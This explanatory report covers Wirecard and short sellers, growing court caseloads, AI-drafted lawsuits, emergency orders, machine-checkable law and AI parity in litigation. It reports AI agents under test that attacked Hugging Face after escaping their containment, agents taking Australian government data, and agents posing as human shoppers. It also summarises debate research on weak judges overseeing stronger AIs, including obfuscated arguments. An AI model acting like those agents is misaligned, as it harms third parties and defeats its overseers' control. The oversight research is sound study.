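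Martin Wambach, an auditor appointed by a German parliamentary inquiry that reported in 2021, concluded that EY had not properly followed up signs of fraud. According to the *Financial Times*, EY relied for three years on documents from a trustee and from Wirecard without asking a bank in Singapore whether it held the money. Writing to the bank would have been the most useful check. Opposition parties also blamed the government, while the governing Social Democrats defended their finance minister, Olaf Scholz. Parliament transferred the private panel's work to BaFin from 2022 and restricted share trading by BaFin's staff.

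Companies often fight short sellers this way. Owen Lamont's "Go Down Fighting" (2012) examined American companies that threatened short sellers, sued them or asked the authorities to investigate them. Over the following year, the companies' shares returned about 2 percent a month less than expected. Many of the short sellers were evidently right that the shares were overpriced, even if the companies had broken no law. A regulator that receives such a complaint should therefore examine the company's accounts as well as the short sellers' trades.

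### The trial in Munich

The criminal trial of Wirecard's former chief executive, Markus Braun, and two other managers opened on December 8, 2022. German criminal trials are inquisitorial, with judges leading the questioning, but this one has not been quick. In February 2025 the judges tried to shorten it by concentrating on the ten most important charges, but new questions kept arising, according to finanzen.at's *Terminprobleme* (2026). In May 2026, Braun's lawyer asked the court to hear 75 more witnesses, including Jan Marsalek, the former Wirecard executive who fled in 2020 and is hiding in Russia.

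As of December 3, 2026, the 298th day of the trial, the court expected prosecutors to request sentences on December 10 and planned to give its verdict on January 14, 2027 (Rhein-Zeitung's *Mammutprozess* says further delay is possible). Oliver Bellenhaus, who ran Wirecard's business in Dubai, has largely confirmed the charges. The former chief accountant denies taking part. Braun accepts there was a huge fraud but says Marsalek's circle stole the proceeds of a real business without his knowledge. In September, the presiding judge said the court had found no sign that this business existed (finanzen.at, *Wirecard-Prozess*, 2026).

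Braun has been in custody since July 2020. The court may order him to give up almost €39 million, but he kept most of his fortune in Wirecard shares, and his holding company is insolvent too. Prosecutors estimate that the fraud cost its victims €3 billion, so they would recover very little even if he were convicted.

### Short sellers who mislead

BaFin's suspicion of short sellers had some basis. An anonymous author can bet against a company, publish a frightening story and take the profit before anyone can check the story. In "Short and Distort" (2020), Joshua Mitts looked for signs of this in 1,720 pseudonymous articles published against American companies between 2010 and 2017. Share prices tended to drop when an article appeared and then rebound sharply. Mitts also found unusual options trading around these articles, and estimated that they caused more than $20 billion of mispricing.

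A price rebound suggests that the article misled investors, but does not prove that it was false. Investors may have overreacted to a fair criticism, or the company may have persuaded them to dismiss a true one. Nobody has a reliable count of false short reports. The results do show why it matters whether short sellers sign their reports. A short seller who signs has a reputation to lose, but an anonymous writer whose claims are discredited can start again under a new name.

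Andrew Left, who runs Citron Research, published under his own name. He became well known for accusing the drug company Valeant of accounting irregularities in 2015, an accusation that proved largely correct. On June 1, 2026, a Los Angeles jury convicted him of running a securities fraud scheme and of 12 related counts, but acquitted him of four others, according to The Standard's *US jury finds investor Andrew Left guilty of securities fraud*. Estimates of his profits range from $16 million to $21 million.

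The prosecution's case was mainly about what Left hid from his readers. In January 2019, for example, he bet against Roku, which makes video-streaming devices, then called the company "uninvestible" on Twitter. Prosecutors said he later gave the impression he had no money in the stock, although he made $700,000 from it that day (The Straits Times' *Famed short-seller Andrew Left found guilty of securities fraud*). In a private message, he compared making money from his followers to taking "candy from a baby". Prosecutors also accused him of tipping off hedge funds in return for a share of their profits and hiding the payments with false invoices.

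Left testified that he believed what he wrote and that no law told him how long to hold a position. His lawyers argued in court papers that withholding information about his own trades did not deprive anyone of property. The Irish Times' *Short seller Andrew Left found guilty of securities fraud* (2026) quotes his warning that a duty to disclose such trades would have a "chilling effect" on truthful information. The concern is fair, but he would have lost little by telling readers that he might sell within the hour, unless he was relying on their not knowing.

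The court may still overturn the verdict. One prosecution witness, the finance chief of a company that Left had criticized, has since been drawn into an insider-trading investigation, although nobody has publicly accused him of wrongdoing. Left's lawyers say the finance chief was the only witness who tied Left to false statements rather than omissions, and that jurors should have known about the investigation. The court scheduled argument on a new trial for December 1 and sentencing for December 8, according to Law Street Media's *When Wall Street’s Watchdogs Become the Suspects*.

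An earlier case against Left shows how hard it can be to judge a short report soon after it appears. In 2012 he claimed that the Chinese property developer Evergrande was insolvent. A Hong Kong tribunal found in 2016 that his report was false and misleading, and banned him from trading there for five years. Evergrande defaulted in 2021. Investors who took the tribunal's ruling as reassurance would have done badly, although the default does not prove that Left was right in 2012.

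### After Hindenburg

Hindenburg Research, which closed in January 2025, was probably the best-known activist short seller of its time. Its report on Nikola, a maker of electric trucks, shows how quickly short sellers can expose fraud. In September 2020 it reported that Nikola had filmed a truck rolling down a hill and presented it as driving under its own power. Nikola's founder resigned within two weeks. Unlike BaFin, the American authorities investigated the company, and a jury convicted the founder of fraud in 2022, though President Trump pardoned him in 2025.

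In November 2026, after Hindenburg had closed, Super Micro Computer, which makes servers for AI, acknowledged an SEC subpoena about matters that Hindenburg had raised in August 2024. A subpoena is only a demand for information, so the accusations remain unproven, but the delay of more than two years shows that even regulators who heed short sellers can be slow.

Other activist short sellers are still working, but more cautiously. Muddy Waters, one of the oldest such firms, used to warn readers that it would start closing "a substantial majority" of its position after publishing a report. According to Institutional Investor's *After Andrew Left’s Conviction, Short Sellers Rewrite the Fine Print*, it has added "possibly all" to that warning. This helps readers, who can now see that the firm may not wait for the predicted fall in price. But a federal criminal investigation of other short sellers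 remains open, and fear of prosecution may also discourage honest ones. The government's position is awkward because the SEC also rewards whistleblowers, including short sellers, who bring it useful evidence.

### When nobody can profit from the truth

A short seller needs shares to borrow. Nobody can short the oven manufacturer if it is a family business, or an AI developer that has not sold shares to the public. An AI agent has no shares of its own, so an investor could only short the company that owns it.

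A short seller also needs evidence she can get without the company's help. Reporters could visit the addresses of Wirecard's supposed partners, but the strongest documents came from an employee. A firm that uses AI agents for its bookkeeping has fewer people who might notice a fraud and report it. An outsider could still call the customers listed in its accounts to check that they exist, and AI would make thousands of such inquiries cheaper. But AI would also make false reports under thousands of names cheaper to write, which would give regulators more reason to distrust the honest ones.

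Finally, the fraud has to be large compared with the company. The hidden thermostat complaints might cost the manufacturer $2 million if they came out. If the company is worth $2 billion, that is 0.1 percent of its value, so an investor who shorted $1 million of its shares could expect to make about $1,000, which is less than the price of an oven to test.

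## Whether courts can keep pace with cheap filings and fast-acting AI agents

If no investor gains by exposing the thermostat complaints, the bakery has to rely on a court, and courts are getting busier. Federal district courts received 303,563 civil cases in fiscal 2025. According to CPR's *MDL Cases Soar*, that was 4 percent more than the year before, or 14 percent more excluding one enormous group of earplug lawsuits. AI can strain courts by making lawsuits cheaper to file, and AI agents can do harm faster than a judge can respond.

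### More lawsuits from people without lawyers

Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, examined more than 4.5 million federal civil cases filed since fiscal 2005, excluding prisoners' cases and mass litigation. For most of that time, about 11 percent of cases involved a pro se litigant, but the share rose from 11.4 percent in fiscal 2023 to 16.8 percent in fiscal 2025. Nearly all the growth came from plaintiffs. It was concentrated in fields such as civil rights and consumer credit, where a plaintiff mainly needs to tell a clear story, with hardly any in patent or securities cases.

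| Federal cases with a pro se litigant | Before AI tools spread | Afterward |
|---|---|---|
| Cases filed per year | 23,210 | 41,490 (fiscal 2025) |
| Docket entries per case in the first 180 days | 16.9 | 23.3 (spring 2025) |
| Dismissed by the judge, among cases that ended within 180 days | 60% | 63% |
| Settled, among the same cases | 20% | 23% |
| Lost by the pro se litigant, among the same cases | 19% | 13% |

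A docket entry is a line in the court's log for a filing, order or hearing. In the average court, early entries in pro se cases rose by 158 percent, because there were nearly twice as many cases and each had more entries. Entries per case also rose when both sides had lawyers, by 23 percent.

Pro se cases did not take longer, however. The share that ended within 180 days stayed within its pre-pandemic range. That is reassuring unless judges kept up by giving each case less attention. In "Lightened Scrutiny" (2011), Bert Huang found that two federal appeals courts became less likely to overturn civil rulings after a surge of immigration appeals, even though the civil cases had not changed. Nobody has yet checked whether something similar is happening in trial courts.

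### Whether AI caused the increase

Shah and Levy also ran an AI-text detector on 200 complaints per year from 2019 to 2026. It flagged one of the 800 complaints from 2019 to 2022 and 18 percent of those from early 2026. With only 200 complaints a year, the true figure for 2026 could be between about 13 and 24 percent. The sample included complaints by lawyers and had too few from pro se litigants, who may use AI more.

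This shows that people use AI to write complaints, but not that they would have stayed out of court without it. Everyone got access to the same tools at about the same time, so there is no group without AI for comparison. Shah and Levy call their study descriptive and do not claim to have measured AI's effect.

Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* argues that too much of the rise in filings is still attributed to AI. It points out that filings began rising in 2021, before ChatGPT, and that households were falling behind on their debts. Federal agencies also cut back on enforcement in 2025. By October, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had dropped or weakened 42 enforcement actions, which may have left people to bring their own suits.

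The debt explanation fits poorly, because people who fall behind on debts usually become defendants, and the number of pro se defendants fell slightly. Weaker enforcement better explains part of the jump in 2025, but the pro se share had already reached 14.5 percent in fiscal 2024, before the change of administration. AI probably explains much of the increase, though nobody can say how much.

Georgetown Law also distrusts AI detectors, which can mistake the writing of non-native English speakers for AI text. That worry is fair in general, but the detector wrongly flagged only one of 800 older complaints, which suggests that the problem matters little here. The detector is more likely to have missed AI text that somebody rewrote. Georgetown Law's objection to treating poor people as a burden on the courts is stronger. Companies use AI too, and a debt collector that files suits in bulk is a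 more obvious strategic party than a tenant with a chatbot. Most debt suits are in state courts, which handle over 90 percent of American cases. Neither Shah and Levy nor other researchers have yet studied those courts in this way.

### More citations, more dismissals

*The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) examines what happens to complaints that seem to be written by AI. The study drew on 12,842 pro se complaints in civil rights and certain other cases under federal statutes. It flagged complaints that combined sentences of similar length, a varied vocabulary and certain words that chatbots favor, all of which are common in AI writing. Some complaints from before ChatGPT also have these features. After adjusting for them, about 14 percent of the later complaints that did not use a court's standard form appeared to be AI-written.

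The flagged complaints cited more law than the others but did worse. Among closed cases, judges dismissed 61.1 percent of the flagged complaints and 53.6 percent of the rest. Plaintiffs with flagged complaints won three of the 47 cases that reached a clear judgment, or 6.4 percent, compared with 8.4 percent for the others. With so few wins, the difference in win rates means little.

The difference in dismissals is more reliable, but it does not show that AI made anyone's complaint worse. A chatbot may add citations without adding the facts a judge needs. It may also encourage people with weak cases to sue, especially if it tends to agree with them. Timing could also matter, because AI-style complaints became more common each year and many of the flagged cases were therefore recent. A recent case that has already closed is likely to have been dismissed quickly by a judge.

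More suits can still help more people, even if each suit is no more likely to succeed than before. In Shah and Levy's data, the number of pro se cases that settled within 180 days rose from about 390 to over 900 a quarter, while early dismissals rose from about 1,200 to over 2,500. Neither study measured what the settlements were worth or how much time the dismissed cases took, so we can't tell whether the additional settlements justified the additional dismissals.

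### How judges hold back a flood

Judges have responded most visibly by regulating the use of AI in filings. In 2023 Brantley Starr, a federal judge in Texas, began requiring lawyers to certify either that they had not used generative AI or that a person had checked its output. Other judges followed with their own versions. The federal appeals court that covers Texas proposed a similar rule, then dropped it in 2024. These orders target errors such as fabricated citations. They don't reduce the number of suits or the time it takes to read each complaint.

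In *Judicial Economy in the Age of AI*, Arbel compares the older ways of reducing court caseloads to a thermostat. When too many cases arrive, judges and legislators make suing harder until the number falls. Congress did this in the 1990s, after a surge of prisoners' lawsuits, by requiring prisoners to finish their prison's grievance procedure before suing. The Supreme Court did it in 2007 and 2009 by requiring a complaint to state facts that make the claim plausible. According to research that Arbel cites, the plausibility rule had little effect on filings except among plaintiffs who represented themselves.

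Arbel objects that each adjustment takes rights away from people with good claims as well as bad ones. Suppose someone has a 1 percent chance of winning $20,000. The $405 fee for a federal suit should deter them, since the claim is worth only $200 on average. But the fee also stops someone with an excellent claim and no savings, unless the court waives it. The fee would not deter a company that expects to gain thousands of dollars from a groundless suit.

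AI may also make weak complaints harder to screen out. Arbel describes the plausibility rule as a test of effort, because a person who does not believe in their case is unlikely to spend weeks drafting a detailed complaint. A chatbot can produce one in minutes, and may invent some of the details. Cohen-Sasson's results suggest that judges still catch many weak complaints despite their polish. However, judges have to read more to do so.

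Arbel thinks it is plausible that civil litigation will double, and says readers should consider his central claim disproven if AI has had no noticeable effect within five to eight years of his 2025 article. His preferred solution is for courts to use AI themselves. Shah and Levy also suggest sending simple cases to magistrate judges or a new lower court, and Cohen-Sasson suggests training court staff to sort incoming cases. Sorting is the most attractive of these ideas because it saves judges' time without making it harder to sue.

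### Why cheaper lawsuits may settle less often

There could be more trials even if there were no more suits. Thompson points out in *Hyperlaw* (2026) that people settle partly to avoid legal bills, so lower bills give them less reason to settle.

Suppose the bakery thinks it has a 75 percent chance of winning $200,000, while the manufacturer puts the bakery's chance at 55 percent. If each side would spend $25,000 on a trial, the bakery will accept anything above $125,000 and the manufacturer will pay up to $135,000, so they can settle. If AI cuts the cost to $10,000 each, the bakery will want at least $140,000 and the manufacturer will offer no more than $120,000, so they will go to trial. Since so few civil cases reach trial now, even a small fall in settlements could double the number of trials. AI might also help the two sides agree on the bakery's chances, which would make settlement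 easier.

Thompson sees an advantage in more trials, because each gives judges a chance to update the law. On this view, liability rules for driverless cars might adapt in a decade or less. That would be shorter than the decades courts took to adjust to railroads, but about as long as patent law took to respond to patent assertion entities. Thompson also expects that overloaded courts might raise fees or narrow the right to sue, which would cancel this advantage.

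### How long a court takes

In the year to June 30, 2026, the median federal civil case lasted 6.9 months, according to U.S. Courts (2026). For cases that went to trial, the median time from filing to trial was 33.7 months. More than a quarter of pending civil cases (125,478) were over three years old.

The 6.9-month figure is a poor guide to any one dispute. It includes cases that the plaintiff dropped or that settled within weeks, and it depends on which cases close in a given year. A year earlier it was 22.5 months, probably because courts had just closed very many old cases. The wait for trial has been steadier, between 33 and 36 months in each of the last five years. A bakery that sued today and refused to settle could expect to wait nearly three years for a jury trial.

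A long wait can change the outcome of a case. The FTC sued Meta in 2020 for monopolizing social networking and lost in November 2025. Batt and Dinçer (2025), in *November 2025 Tech Litigation Roundup*, report that the judge relied on how much social media had changed since the case began, with Meta now competing against TikTok and YouTube in short videos. The FTC might have lost a quicker trial too, but a company whose market changes every year has a good reason to let a case drag on.

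### Emergency orders

Courts can act quickly through temporary restraining orders, which a judge can issue under Federal Rule 65 within hours and without hearing from the other side. The applicant must give sworn facts showing that they will suffer immediate harm that money cannot repair. Their lawyer must describe any attempt to warn the opponent, or explain why the court should not require a warning. The applicant normally has to post a bond in case the order turns out to be wrong. The order can usually last up to 14 days, and the judge can extend it for the same period.

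A longer order, called a preliminary injunction, requires notice to the other side and usually a hearing. The Supreme Court held in *Winter v. NRDC* (2008) that the person asking for one must also show that they are likely to win the case and that the order would be fair to both sides and serve the public interest.

These orders can work against automated systems. In February 2010 Microsoft asked a federal court in Virginia to help stop Waledac, a network of hijacked computers that sent spam. Microsoft did not know who ran the network, so it sued 27 unnamed people. The judge quickly ordered the company that managed .com addresses to cut off 277 addresses that the operators were using to control the network. The order worked because a known American company could carry it out. But Microsoft had spent months investigating before suing, which few victims could afford.

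An emergency order is therefore useful against ongoing harm that somebody has already traced. It binds an AI agent's owner, the owner's employees and anyone who knowingly helps them, so the judge needs to know the identity of at least one of them. Batt and Dinçer list a case in which the plaintiff knew this, Amazon's November 2025 suit against the AI company Perplexity for sending agents into Amazon's online store disguised as human shoppers.

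### Two incidents in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI's technical report dates the attack to July 11 to 13. Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16, and OpenAI worked out on July 20 that its agents were probably responsible. An emergency court order issued on the day of the disclosure would have come three days after the attack ended, and Hugging Face apparently could not yet have told a judge whom to restrain.

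OpenAI announced the incident on July 21. California's attorney general sent the company a subpoena in October and sued it on November 16, 126 days after an attack that had lasted about two and a half days. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that the state wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them. OpenAI replied that every major AI company faces the same problem and that it had already strengthened its safeguards. No court has ruled on the attorney general's claim, reported in the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), that the attack was "entirely foreseeable".

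California also seeks civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI told the state it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, the penalty would be only $200,000 per defendant. A court could count far more violations, for example by treating each misleading statement to the public as a separate one.

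The complaint also says OpenAI models obtained private data from Australian government websites in June. Access to an Australian Medicare portal that month came up at a parliamentary hearing in October. A hearing can establish what happened and embarrass those responsible, but it can't compensate anyone.

Four months is not slow for a government lawsuit, since investigators need time to find out what happened. A suit filed that quickly can still deter the next incident, and OpenAI had reasons to spend money on safeguards before anyone sued it. But in both cases, only technical controls run by the company or by the organizations whose systems the agents entered could have limited the harm as it happened.

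### Speed limits that work without a judge

People who trust institutions can reply that courts do not have to act in milliseconds if an automatic brake is already in place. Stock markets are the best example. During the Flash Crash of May 2010, an automatic rule at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in the main stock-index future for five seconds. Prices then steadied and began to recover, according to a report American regulators published that September.

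Regulators afterward extended this kind of brake to individual shares. Since 2013, exchanges have kept each share's price within a band around its average over the previous five minutes. For most large companies, the band is 5 percent either way during most of the day. If the price stays at the edge for 15 seconds, trading stops for five minutes. Regulators also lowered the threshold for halting the whole market from a 10 percent fall to a 7 percent fall. The market fell about 9 percent in the Flash Crash, which was not enough to trigger a halt under the old threshold.

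The market-wide halt had its first real test in March 2020, when the pandemic triggered it four times in ten days. Trading resumed in an orderly way each time. A working group of exchanges and trading firms later concluded that the halts had worked as intended, though its members were partly judging their own system.

Other tests went less well. On August 24, 2015, the rules for individual securities caused nearly 1,300 halts in 471 funds and shares. The halts added to the confusion because traders could not tell what a fund was worth while some of the shares it held were not trading. China introduced a market-wide halt in January 2016 and abandoned it within four days. Its thresholds were so low that investors seem to have rushed to sell before trading stopped, which pushed prices down to the threshold.

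A halt also misses any harm that its trigger does not measure. In August 2012 faulty software at Knight Capital, an American trading firm, sent millions of unintended orders in 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. The prices of most of the shares involved did not move far enough to set off a halt.

On balance, trading halts have been useful, and they show that rules can be applied at machine speed if people settle the details beforehand. But exchanges have advantages that are hard to reproduce elsewhere. All traders have to go through them, the price gives a clear warning, and a five-minute pause does little damage if the alarm is false. AI agents act across the internet without a single point of control or a single number that shows when they are doing harm.

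There are still narrower ways to slow agents down. A bank could limit how many payments an agent makes in an hour, and a company could make its agents wait before doing anything irreversible. If the oven manufacturer's software had kept every deleted complaint for 90 days, somebody might have noticed the ones about thermostats before they were permanently erased.

### Law that machines can check

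Some researchers want to go further and have software apply the law each time an agent acts. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) complain that courts answer questions about AI agents "slowly, retrospectively, and through analogue legal processes". They propose registering every agent to a person or company that is legally responsible for it. The agent would carry a digital document setting out what it may do, and software would check each action against that document and the current law. That person or company could withdraw the agent's authority at any time.

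Suppose the bakery's purchasing agent may spend up to $5,000 per order with approved suppliers. If it tries to buy a $20,000 oven, the check on its limits blocks the payment, and the bakery does not have to sue to get its money back. If the agent makes a bad purchase within its limits, the register shows the seller and the court who is responsible. The register would therefore supply the name and address Hadfield wants from a registry.

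In "Law-Following AI" (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues propose instead that developers train agents to refuse illegal instructions, as a decent employee would. Such an agent could apply a vague standard to new facts, which a fixed list of limits cannot do. But its owner would have to trust its judgment, and if that judgment is the problem, a separate check is more dependable.

Both approaches are largely untested. Blycha and colleagues list practical testing and an analysis of possible attacks among the work still to do. A spending limit is easy to turn into code, but much of the law that matters in a dispute like the bakery's consists of duties that are harder to encode, such as the duty to act reasonably. The checks also protect people only from agents that have to pass through them, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face had already escaped the environment that was supposed to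 contain them.

Fast enforcement can also spread a legal mistake. Blycha and colleagues mention Robodebt, an Australian government program that automatically demanded repayment of welfare benefits. It estimated people's fortnightly earnings by averaging their yearly income, which the law did not allow, and wrongly claimed money from more than 400,000 people. The program began in 2015, but the government did not concede in court that such a debt was unlawful until November 2019.

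## Whether giving both sides AI restores parity

If AI makes the manufacturer's legal work cheaper, the bakery can use AI too. Whether this restores parity (rough equality in skill, money, information and speed) depends partly on which side gains more from the tools, and partly on whether a judge can still tell who is right when both sides have them.

### Who gains most from AI help

The best evidence comes from trials with law students. In *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024), 59 students wrote a complaint, a contract, part of an employee handbook and a client memo. Each student used GPT-4, the most advanced general-purpose model then available, on two of the four tasks, and the graders did not know which. Students with GPT-4 worked 12 to 32 percent faster, but the quality of their work barely changed. The largest gain was on the contract,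 where grades rose by 0.24 points on a four-point scale.

On the complaint and the contract, GPT-4 improved weaker students' work the most. Without GPT-4, a student who scored one grade point higher than a classmate on another task could expect to score 0.66 points higher on the complaint. With GPT-4, that expected lead shrank to 0.16 points. The gap in speed did not narrow, because GPT-4 saved strong and weak students about the same amount of time.

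Some of this leveling may come from strong students doing worse. *AI Assistance in Legal Analysis* (Choi and Schwarcz, 2023) found that on law exams, GPT-4 greatly helped students at the bottom of the class but hurt those at the top. Minnesota Law's *Research Insights* describes a newer trial in which about 100 students used AI to revise a memo. Weak drafts often improved, but strong ones sometimes got worse. This parity may not last, because good lawyers can learn when to ignore the software.

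Newer tools help more. In *AI-Powered Lawyering*, Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2026) tested o1-preview, an OpenAI model that reasons before answering, and Vincent AI, which looks up legal sources. The trial had 127 students, according to Michigan Law (2025). Both tools improved the quality of the students' work, and productivity rose by 50 to 130 percent in five of the six tasks. An earlier version of the paper reports that o1-preview led to some invented material, while students with Vincent AI made about as many such errors as those without AI.

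Lawyers for poor clients also seem to benefit from AI. Chien and Kim (2025), in *Generative AI and Legal Aid*, gave 91 people working in legal aid paid AI tools for up to two months, and 90 percent said they became more productive. Only a quarter reported a medium to high increase, according to Law360's *Study Sees Promise for Gen AI Tools in Closing Justice Gap*. These are self-reports, and nobody checked whether clients won more often. The study has firmer evidence that support helps. Participants chosen by lottery to also receive office hours and examples from colleagues did significantly better on a range of measures than those who had only the tools. If the manufacturer's lawyers have training and technical staff, the bakery will need support as well as the same AI subscription.

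AI may also give people without lawyers better answers than they could otherwise get. In a blind comparison on 40 contract-law questions, AI systems did about as well as the best participating law professors, according to Stanford University (2026). *An AI Playground for the Courts* (Ho and Martin, 2026) reports that professors preferred the AI's answer to a colleague's about 75 percent of the time and rated 3.5 percent of AI answers harmful. However, these were questions that law students might ask, and the bakery's owner may not know which facts to mention and may not recognize a harmful answer.

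### Why equal gains can leave results unchanged

None of these studies set one AI user against another. Curl and colleagues distinguish a lawyer's output, such as a brief, from the outcome the client wants, such as winning. A better brief helps the bakery only if the manufacturer's brief improves less. Curl and colleagues therefore expect that when both sides become more productive, each will have to do more work to get the same result.

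The contest model, in which each side's chance of winning depends on its relative effort, shows how this could happen. Suppose the facts favor neither side, $200,000 is at stake and legal work costs $500 an hour. Each side then spends a quarter of the stake. The table shows what happens if AI cuts the hourly cost to $50.

| Who has AI | Bakery's chance of winning | Spending by each side | Total hours of work before the judge |
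|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side | 50% | $50,000 | 200 |
| Manufacturer only | 9% | $16,500 | 364 |
| Both sides | 50% | $50,000 | 2,000 |

Giving both sides AI restores parity here, but leaves neither better off than before. Both will still buy the tools, because a side without them is much worse off if its opponent has them.

The result changes if the bakery cannot afford $50,000. Let B be the most it can spend and V the amount at stake. If the manufacturer can spend as much as is worthwhile, the bakery's chance of winning is

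p = √(B/V)

With $10,000 to spend, the bakery wins about 22 percent of the time. Cheaper legal work does not change this, because the hourly cost is not in the formula. The bakery can buy ten times as many hours, but so can the manufacturer. In this model, giving both sides AI removes a difference in the cost of legal work but not a difference in budgets.

AI helps the poorer side far more when there is a limit to how much legal work is useful. Suppose that after 100 hours neither side can add anything that would sway the judge. At $500 an hour, the bakery's $10,000 buys 20 hours, and the manufacturer buys 69. If AI lowers the price to $50 an hour, each side can reach the limit for $5,000, and the bakery's chance rises to 50 percent. Curl and colleagues accept that such limits may exist, since some legal questions are only so complicated and courts often restrict the length of filings. An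 eviction or a debt suit with a simple defense probably comes close to this case. A dispute about why an oven caught fire may not, because each side can always pay for another test.

Contracts have already grown in the way Curl and colleagues fear litigation will. The typical merger agreement went from 35 single-spaced pages in 1996 to 88 in 2016, though some of the added pages may deal with real risks.

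Even if this argument is right, AI could lower prices by taking over work that lawyers can't bill for. Curl and colleagues cite a 2017 survey in which lawyers did only 2.3 hours of billable work in an eight-hour day. They charged $260 an hour on average but effectively earned $25 to $40, because they spent the rest of the day finding clients, handling paperwork and collecting payments. Software that did those chores would let a small firm's lawyer take more cases without giving the other side more arguments to answer.

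### Whether both sides would have the same AI

A rich litigant cannot simply buy much better legal AI at the moment. Ho and Martin asked several products to find every federal crime in the United States Code. A tool from Westlaw, a leading legal database, found fewer than half as many as Google's Gemini Deep Research and invented 121 provisions. The general-purpose models that anyone can subscribe to may therefore be better than some specialist products, which would help poorer litigants. Legal aid groups do not seem slow to adopt AI either. In Everlaw's *Access to Justice AI landscape*, 74 percent of legal aid professionals said they used it, compared with 37 percent in a separate survey of legal professionals. However, Everlaw sells legal software, and the two surveys covered different groups.

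Money still matters when both sides have AI, because a longer search costs more. Ho and Martin gave an AI agent a federal rulemaking with 88,800 public comments and asked which objections the agency had failed to answer. In 18 minutes it produced a useful memo with citations. But the agent had looked at only the top ten results of each search, apparently to save money, so it could have missed objections without the memo's readers knowing. A party with a larger budget could pay for an exhaustive search or for a hundred searches with different terms.

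The manufacturer also has an advantage in private data. It can give its AI the expert reports, depositions and settlement amounts from every oven claim it has defended, while the bakery's AI has only public records and whatever discovery produces. AI could widen this gap, since old files are more valuable when software can read all of them in an afternoon.

The law also restricts the weaker side more. A company's lawyers may use AI freely if they check the result, but a business that offers AI advice directly to tenants or debtors risks a suit for practicing law without a license. LegalZoom, which automates legal forms, has faced such suits for years. After one in Missouri, it agreed to compensate customers and change its business. States that have tried looser rules are moving in different directions. Arizona had authorized 136 law businesses with nontraditional ownership by 2025, up from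 19 in 2022. In Utah, the number of businesses in a similar program fell from 39 to 11 after the state's supreme court tightened the requirements.

### Debates between AI systems

Even perfectly matched advocates need a judge who can tell which of them is right. AI safety researchers study this problem through debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers before a weaker judge. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed the method in "AI Safety via Debate" (2018) as a way for people to supervise systems more capable than themselves. They hoped that exposing a lie would usually be easier than defending one.

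In early experiments, the benefit of debate depended on what the judge could see. In "Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers" (2024), Akbir Khan and colleagues had AI systems argue about a story that the judge could not read. The debaters could quote passages, and the judge could see which quotations were genuine. Debate raised accuracy from 60 to 88 percent for human judges and from 48 to 76 percent for AI judges. In "On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs" (2024), Zachary Kenton and colleagues tested AI judges on more kinds of task, including math and coding. Debate beat hearing from a single adviser, but it clearly beat letting the judge answer alone only when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked. Much of the benefit of debate may therefore come from bringing out hidden facts, as discovery does.

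Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied cases in which the judge could see everything. One AI proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem, another criticized it, and a weaker AI decided whether it was correct. Compared with hearing only the proposer, adding the critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of the five combinations of models tested and made no difference in the other two. Debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at recognizing wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarizing them. Further rounds of rebuttal didn't help. Five combinations are too few to establish a rule, but the finding is plausible for courts too, because an opponent who understands the evidence no better than the judge has little to teach her.

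*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports results for both human and AI judges. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated scientific and technological topics that few people know much about. About half the judges started with a mistaken belief about the general topic. The share of human judges with the right answer rose from 41 percent before reading a debate to 58 percent afterward. Guessing would have been right half the time, so even after the debate these judges did only slightly better than chance. Questioning a single AI expert that argued for one answer did not help. Among the AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 85 to 90 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4 seemed to get worse.

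Carro and colleagues also tested groups of judges, which makes their study more relevant to juries. A weighted vote among several people raised accuracy from 46 to 65 percent, the best result for human judges. Discussion was less reliable. When similar judges deliberated, those in the minority gave up correct answers more often than wrong ones. The opposite happened in diverse groups, which is some reason to want varied juries.

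Oversight gets harder as the gap in ability grows. Joshua Engels and colleagues measured this in "Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight" (2025) with four games in which a weaker AI had to supervise a stronger one. They expressed the gap in Elo points, the scale used to rank chess players. In chess, a player with a 400-point advantage is expected to score about 91 percent. At that gap, the weaker AI succeeded about 52 percent of the time in debate and less than 14 percent of the time in the other three games.

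### Arguments whose flaw neither side can find

An honest debater can lose even when it is as capable as its opponent. Suppose the manufacturer's AI argues in a 50-step statistical analysis that the thermostat did not cause the fire. Because the burned thermostat failed a test, the bakery's AI has good reason to think the conclusion is wrong, but it cannot find the mistake. Each step looks 98 percent likely to be right. If the steps are independent, the chance that all 50 are right is only about 36 percent. But if one step is wrong and the judge checks ten at random, she has an 80 percent chance of missing it.

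The bakery's AI can only report that the analysis must contain an error somewhere. A dishonest opponent would say the same about a sound analysis, so the judge learns little from the objection. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano called such cases "obfuscated arguments" in 2020, after seeing the problem in human debates about physics questions. The manufacturer may not be lying, since its own AI may be unable to identify the faulty step.

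Jonah Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed a partial solution in 2025. One AI divides its argument into smaller claims, and the other estimates how likely each claim is to be true. The first AI must then show that a particular estimate is wrong. Their proof that honesty is the better strategy under these rules assumes that tiny changes in the estimates do not change the final answer, but in a long chain of legal or statistical reasoning they might. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) instead has AI systems work together to reduce a disagreement to simple points that a weak judge can check. Some courts already make opposing experts list what they agree and disagree about, but a party that benefits from confusion has little reason to cooperate honestly.

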